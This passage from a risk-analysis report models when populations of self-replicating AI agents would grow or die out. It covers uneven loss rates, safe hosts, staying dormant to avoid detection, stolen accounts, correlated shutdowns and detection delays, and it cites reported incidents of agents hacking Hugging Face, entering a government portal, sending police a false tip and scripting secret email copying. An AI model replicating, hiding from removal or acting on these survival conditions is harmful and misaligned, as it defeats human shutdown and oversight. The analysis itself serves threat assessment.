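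The critical size is very sensitive to g. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values of g between 0.025 and 0.069. Across that range, with the other numbers in the example unchanged, the critical size falls from about 1,800 to 88. They treat the fits only as a consistency check, because each uses three data points and the test doesn't involve adding units. In one variant, useful work grows more slowly than the number of units, and the critical size rises to 1,714. In another, units in large groups interfere with one another, and only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

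Crawley and Tanaka assume that "the probability of a unit being lost is independent of the population size", which they say fits units that exhaust their budgets, or whose credentials expire, at a constant rate. As a "natural extension", they suggest a loss fraction μ(N) that depends on population size, since defenders may detect larger populations more easily. They do not discuss loss fractions that differ between units. Their model lets units have different tools and budgets but holds the mix fixed as the population changes, whereas uneven losses would change the mix by removing the exposed units first. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, likewise use a fixed clearance rate, 0.05 per cycle, in an SIS model of infections that spread between AI agents.

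### When some places are safer than others

The following derivation is this report's own. Suppose that new units land at random in places with different loss fractions, for example on a closely watched cloud account or on a server that nobody looks at. Every unit adds κq units per interval wherever it is. The earlier formula for machines with different removal rates then carries over, with the mean of 1/μ as the average lifetime, and the population grows if

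κq × E[1/μ] > 1.

If 90% of places have a loss fraction of 0.5 and 10% have one of 0.01, the average loss fraction is 0.451. Putting that average into the original equation implies that the population grows only if κq is above 0.45. But the mean of 1/μ is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8, so the true critical value is 1/11.8, or about 0.085. This is the same averaging error as with infected machines, and here it overstates the critical value about fivefold.

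The population can also shrink before it grows. With 1,000 new units and a κq of 0.2, which is above the true threshold but below the apparent one, the number falls to about 300 after 11 intervals as the exposed units disappear. It passes 1,000 again after about 72 intervals and then doubles every 34. A test that stopped after ten intervals would show a 69% decline.

Collaboration changes the critical success rate from μ/κ to 1/(κE[1/μ]) but leaves the rest of the formula for the critical size unchanged. The table uses the numbers from Crawley and Tanaka's example, with κ at 2.5. The loss fraction is 0.5 in ordinary places and 0.01 in safe ones.

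| Share of new units landing in safe places | Critical κq | Critical size, using the average loss fraction | Critical size, using the mean of 1/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 463 | 463 |
| 0.5% | 0.40 | 447 | 117 |
| 1% | 0.34 | 432 | 48 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 403 | 17 |
| 10% | 0.085 | 232 | 2 |

If only one new unit in a hundred lands in a safe place, the critical size falls almost tenfold. The last row should not be taken literally, since what happens to two units is a matter of chance, but it means the tested group of 16 is already above the threshold.

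The last column assumes that units are already split between safe and exposed places in their long-run proportions. In the 1% row, that puts a third of them in safe places. A newly launched group has only 1% of its units there, so it would need more than 48 units to take off. It would never need more than 463, because above that size even the exposed units replace themselves.

This affects the tests that Crawley and Tanaka propose, in which AI companies would run gradually larger populations in controlled environments, measure how success scales with size, estimate κ and μ, and keep deployments below the critical size. A company that measures μ over the first few intervals gets the average loss fraction, so its estimate of the critical size is too high. To avoid this, it would need to keep tracking the surviving units, and its test environment would need to include places as neglected as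 the worst ones outside.

### Where the calculation breaks down

New units may not land at random. A unit on a neglected company network will probably find other machines on the same network. If half of all new units land in the same kind of place as the unit that created them and the rest land at random, the critical κq in the 90/10 example drops from 0.085 to 0.018. If all of them do, it drops to 0.01, because the population in the safe places can then sustain itself without units elsewhere. The opposite bias is just as possible, because a computer powerful enough to run a good model is probably worth monitoring. Safe places may then receive far fewer than 10% of new units.

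Safe places can also run out. Suppose there are 1,000, each with room for one unit, and any unit that arrives at an occupied one fails to start. With κq at 0.2, the population levels off at about 1,060 units, 680 of them in safe places. It would keep growing only if κq were above 0.56, high enough for the units in ordinary places to sustain growth on their own. Crawley and Tanaka similarly note that κ would have to fall with N if computers or credentials became scarce.

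A unit may have to be mostly inactive to stay hidden. If units in safe places work at a twentieth of the normal pace, each adds only as many units over its long life as a normal unit would in five intervals. The critical κq then goes back up to 0.43, close to the value calculated from the average loss fraction.

Defenders also learn. If they work out what the copies in safe places have in common, those places stop being safe. A population with κq at 0.2 would then shrink by about 26% per interval, whatever its earlier growth rate. Learning that depends on population size has an effect even when all places are alike. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, doubling the population from 463 raises the success rate only from 20% to 21.9%. If the doubling also raised the loss fraction from 0.50 to 0.55, the extra losses would cancel the benefit of collaboration, and the larger population would not take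 off.

### Neglected devices and expensive computing

Malware gives some reason to expect uneven losses. Conficker lasted longest among owners who rarely replaced their computers, and QSnatch remained on storage devices that their owners thought they had cleaned. A replicator running on such devices would benefit from the same neglect. Crawley and Tanaka mention a closer precedent, cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking can continue only where owners don't notice the extra load or don't trace its cause.

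A study by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, published in the autumn of 2026, suggests that small AI models may be only months away from spreading across insecure household devices. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* reports that the researchers warn of botnets that would be slow but hard to shut down. According to *The AI That Refuses to Die*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or about 34,000 a day. A larger model did the spreading in a separate test of copying between devices, so the study does not show a small model sustaining itself. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that self-replicating models are coming but that their form and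 consequences are "a completely open question". He objected to the word self-replicating because the researchers split the model across devices.

Splitting a model across devices also changes how long each unit lasts. A unit that needs all 15 of its devices and has no spares stops as soon as someone unplugs or cleans any one of them. At 0.67% per day, the removal rate that would explain the QSnatch figures, a single device stays infected for 150 days on average, but a group of 15 lasts only 10 days. The reduction is greater if removal times on each device follow the heavy-tailed power law S(t) = 1/(1 + t/10). The mean for one device is then infinite, but the chance that all 15 last for t days is 1/(1 + t/10)^15, which gives a mean of 17 hours. These figures assume that owners act independently and that the unit can't replace a lost device. Without replacements, neglected devices that stay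 infected for a long time would be of almost no use to a model that had to be split among many devices.

Running a larger model in one place avoids that problem but needs expensive hardware or a paid account. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, researchers at the security company Symantec observe that "running a model always costs someone money", whether in processing time or in fees for each token. The attackers Symantec studied passed this cost on to strangers by using their AI services without permission, which also helped the attackers avoid bans by model providers. Victims may take weeks to notice, but unlike the owner of a router infected with VPNFilter, someone who pays by the token gets a monthly bill. That gives them a reason to investigate, which gets stronger as more copies use the same account.

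Suppose a stolen account has a spending limit of $1,000 and each copy uses $10 a day. One copy could run for 100 days, ten copies for ten days and 100 copies for one day. The loss rate rises in proportion to the number of copies sharing the account, so it is an example of Crawley and Tanaka's μ(N). To keep growing, the population would have to find new accounts as fast as it added copies.

### Losing many copies at once

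All the thresholds so far depend on the average number of units, which is a good guide only if units disappear more or less independently. Infected home computers nearly do, since one owner's cleanup has little to do with another's. Copies of an AI agent that share a credential, a cloud provider or a company's servers can all stop at once when someone revokes the credential or closes the account.

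Suppose a population of self-copying AI agents doubles every 10 days, except that once every 30 days on average an event removes 95% of all copies. These events remove an average of 3.2% of the population per day. If the same losses fell on copies independently, the population would double every 18 days. With shared losses, the expected number of copies also doubles every 18 days, but almost every population dies out. The average is high only because a few lucky populations go unusually long without an event. A typical population grows only if its growth rate between events exceeds the average loss in the logarithm of its size, which is ln 20 every 30 days, or 10% per day. In this example, the typical population halves about every 23 days. To persist, it would need to double in 7 days or less between events, whereas doubling every 22 days would be enough if losses were independent.

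The same arithmetic applies to Crawley and Tanaka's joint attempts, because all units gain together when an attempt succeeds and none gains when it fails. With κ at 2.5 and μ at 0.5, a success triples the population and a failure halves it. At their critical success rate of 20%, the expected size is steady, but a typical population shrinks because it halves four times for every time it triples. It needs a success rate of about 39% to hold steady, which by their formula for p(N) takes roughly 900,000 units, compared with 463 for a 20% rate. The gap is smaller when the population changes less in each interval. With κ at 0.05 and μ at 0.01, the critical rate μ/κ is still 20%, but a typical population needs only about 530 units to hold steady.

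Shared losses therefore make a population more fragile than its average loss fraction suggests, if the copies depend on something shared. Whether they do depends on how the population adds units. Copies that use one stolen key to a commercial model all stop when the provider revokes the key. When copies of a downloadable model run on separately hacked computers, someone has to find and clean each computer, as with ordinary malware. Sharing can also help a population for a while, because every copy on an account can keep running while the account's owner fails to notice them.

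### How hard shutdown would be

Researchers who think that shutdown would be hard mostly have the second situation in mind, in which copies run on hardware in many places. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), there is "no single off switch" once an agent has left the infrastructure where it started and begun to replicate, and nobody owns the growing population or can easily shut it down. The paper predicts that containment will become much harder as replication moves to cheaper hardware. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of agents on the open internet, where no party could enforce a shutdown everywhere. The controls they discuss include caps on the number of agents and on spending. A spending cap, like the retirement of old machines,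 limits how long a unit can run, but someone has to impose it on the accounts that the agents use, including stolen ones.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March 2026. According to a published summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), these agents could plausibly have set up small unauthorized deployments and may have had reasons to do so, but they could not have protected those deployments well against a company trying to shut them down. This agrees with the calculation for shared losses, since a company can stop everything on its own servers. The report covers only models from before the Hugging Face attack, and newer models are more capable.

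The two positions are closer than they look, because METR asked what happens when a company is actively trying to shut agents down, while the other researchers mostly worry about agents that no one can reach. For copies that a company or provider can reach, removal time is the time until someone notices them plus the time it takes to stop them. If stopping them is quick, the distribution of removal times depends mostly on how long people take to notice.

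### Detection delays in 2026

Nobody has measured how long escaped AI replicators last, because there are no known cases. According to *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but full escape remains hypothetical. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

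The incident reports do record when some unauthorized acts occurred and when the developer found out. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives a timeline of that attack. The activity that led to it began in May, and the attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find evidence against its agents on 20 July.

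In OpenAI's other case, an agent got into Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June while looking for statistics that were not public, according to *AI извън контрол*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The company discovered this months later, and judging by the article's dates, the news came out around 24 September. The article also describes an Anthropic model that submitted a false witness tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police.

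| Case | Date of the act | Developer found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July (peak) | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | About 24 September | About 98 days |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to the police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

These three detection delays can't stand in for a distribution of removal times, because none of them shows how long an agent kept running. The false tip was a single act, and the model probably finished its task long before anyone found out. The attack on Hugging Face lasted longer, with about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But that is how long the agents worked on Hugging Face, not how long they could have avoided removal. The starting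 date for the Hugging Face delay is also uncertain. The delay is at least seven weeks if counted from the first activity in May instead of the peak.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, examines the most detailed record, the agents' messages and reasoning, from 26 June to 13 July. About 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The times of an agent's first and last messages could show how long it was active on the board. That would be a removal time only if someone had stopped the agent, and the period examined ends a week before OpenAI knew there were agents to stop.

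Known cases also make detection look faster than it is, because cases with long delays are still undiscovered. Suppose that incidents occurred evenly over six months, and that each had the same chance of being discovered on any given day, with an average delay of 180 days. At the end of the six months, only 37% would have been discovered, with an average delay of 51 days. In the autumn of 2026, outside researchers found a fleet of agents that had been trying to get around another company's anti-bot protections from a cloud platform run by the Chinese company Tencent. The researchers expect that there are more undiscovered fleets like it, according to Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email but had never run them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, this had happened a few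 weeks earlier, but the article gives only the delay until disclosure, not until discovery.

Laboratory tests of replication include removal, but the researchers choose how it works. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the Shanghai AI Laboratory in which an automated process periodically removes running services. This is like a company wiping its machines on a schedule, so no copy that stays in place can outlast the gap between two removals. Such a test can measure whether a model adds copies faster than a known removal process deletes them, but not how unevenly real owners and providers would remove them.
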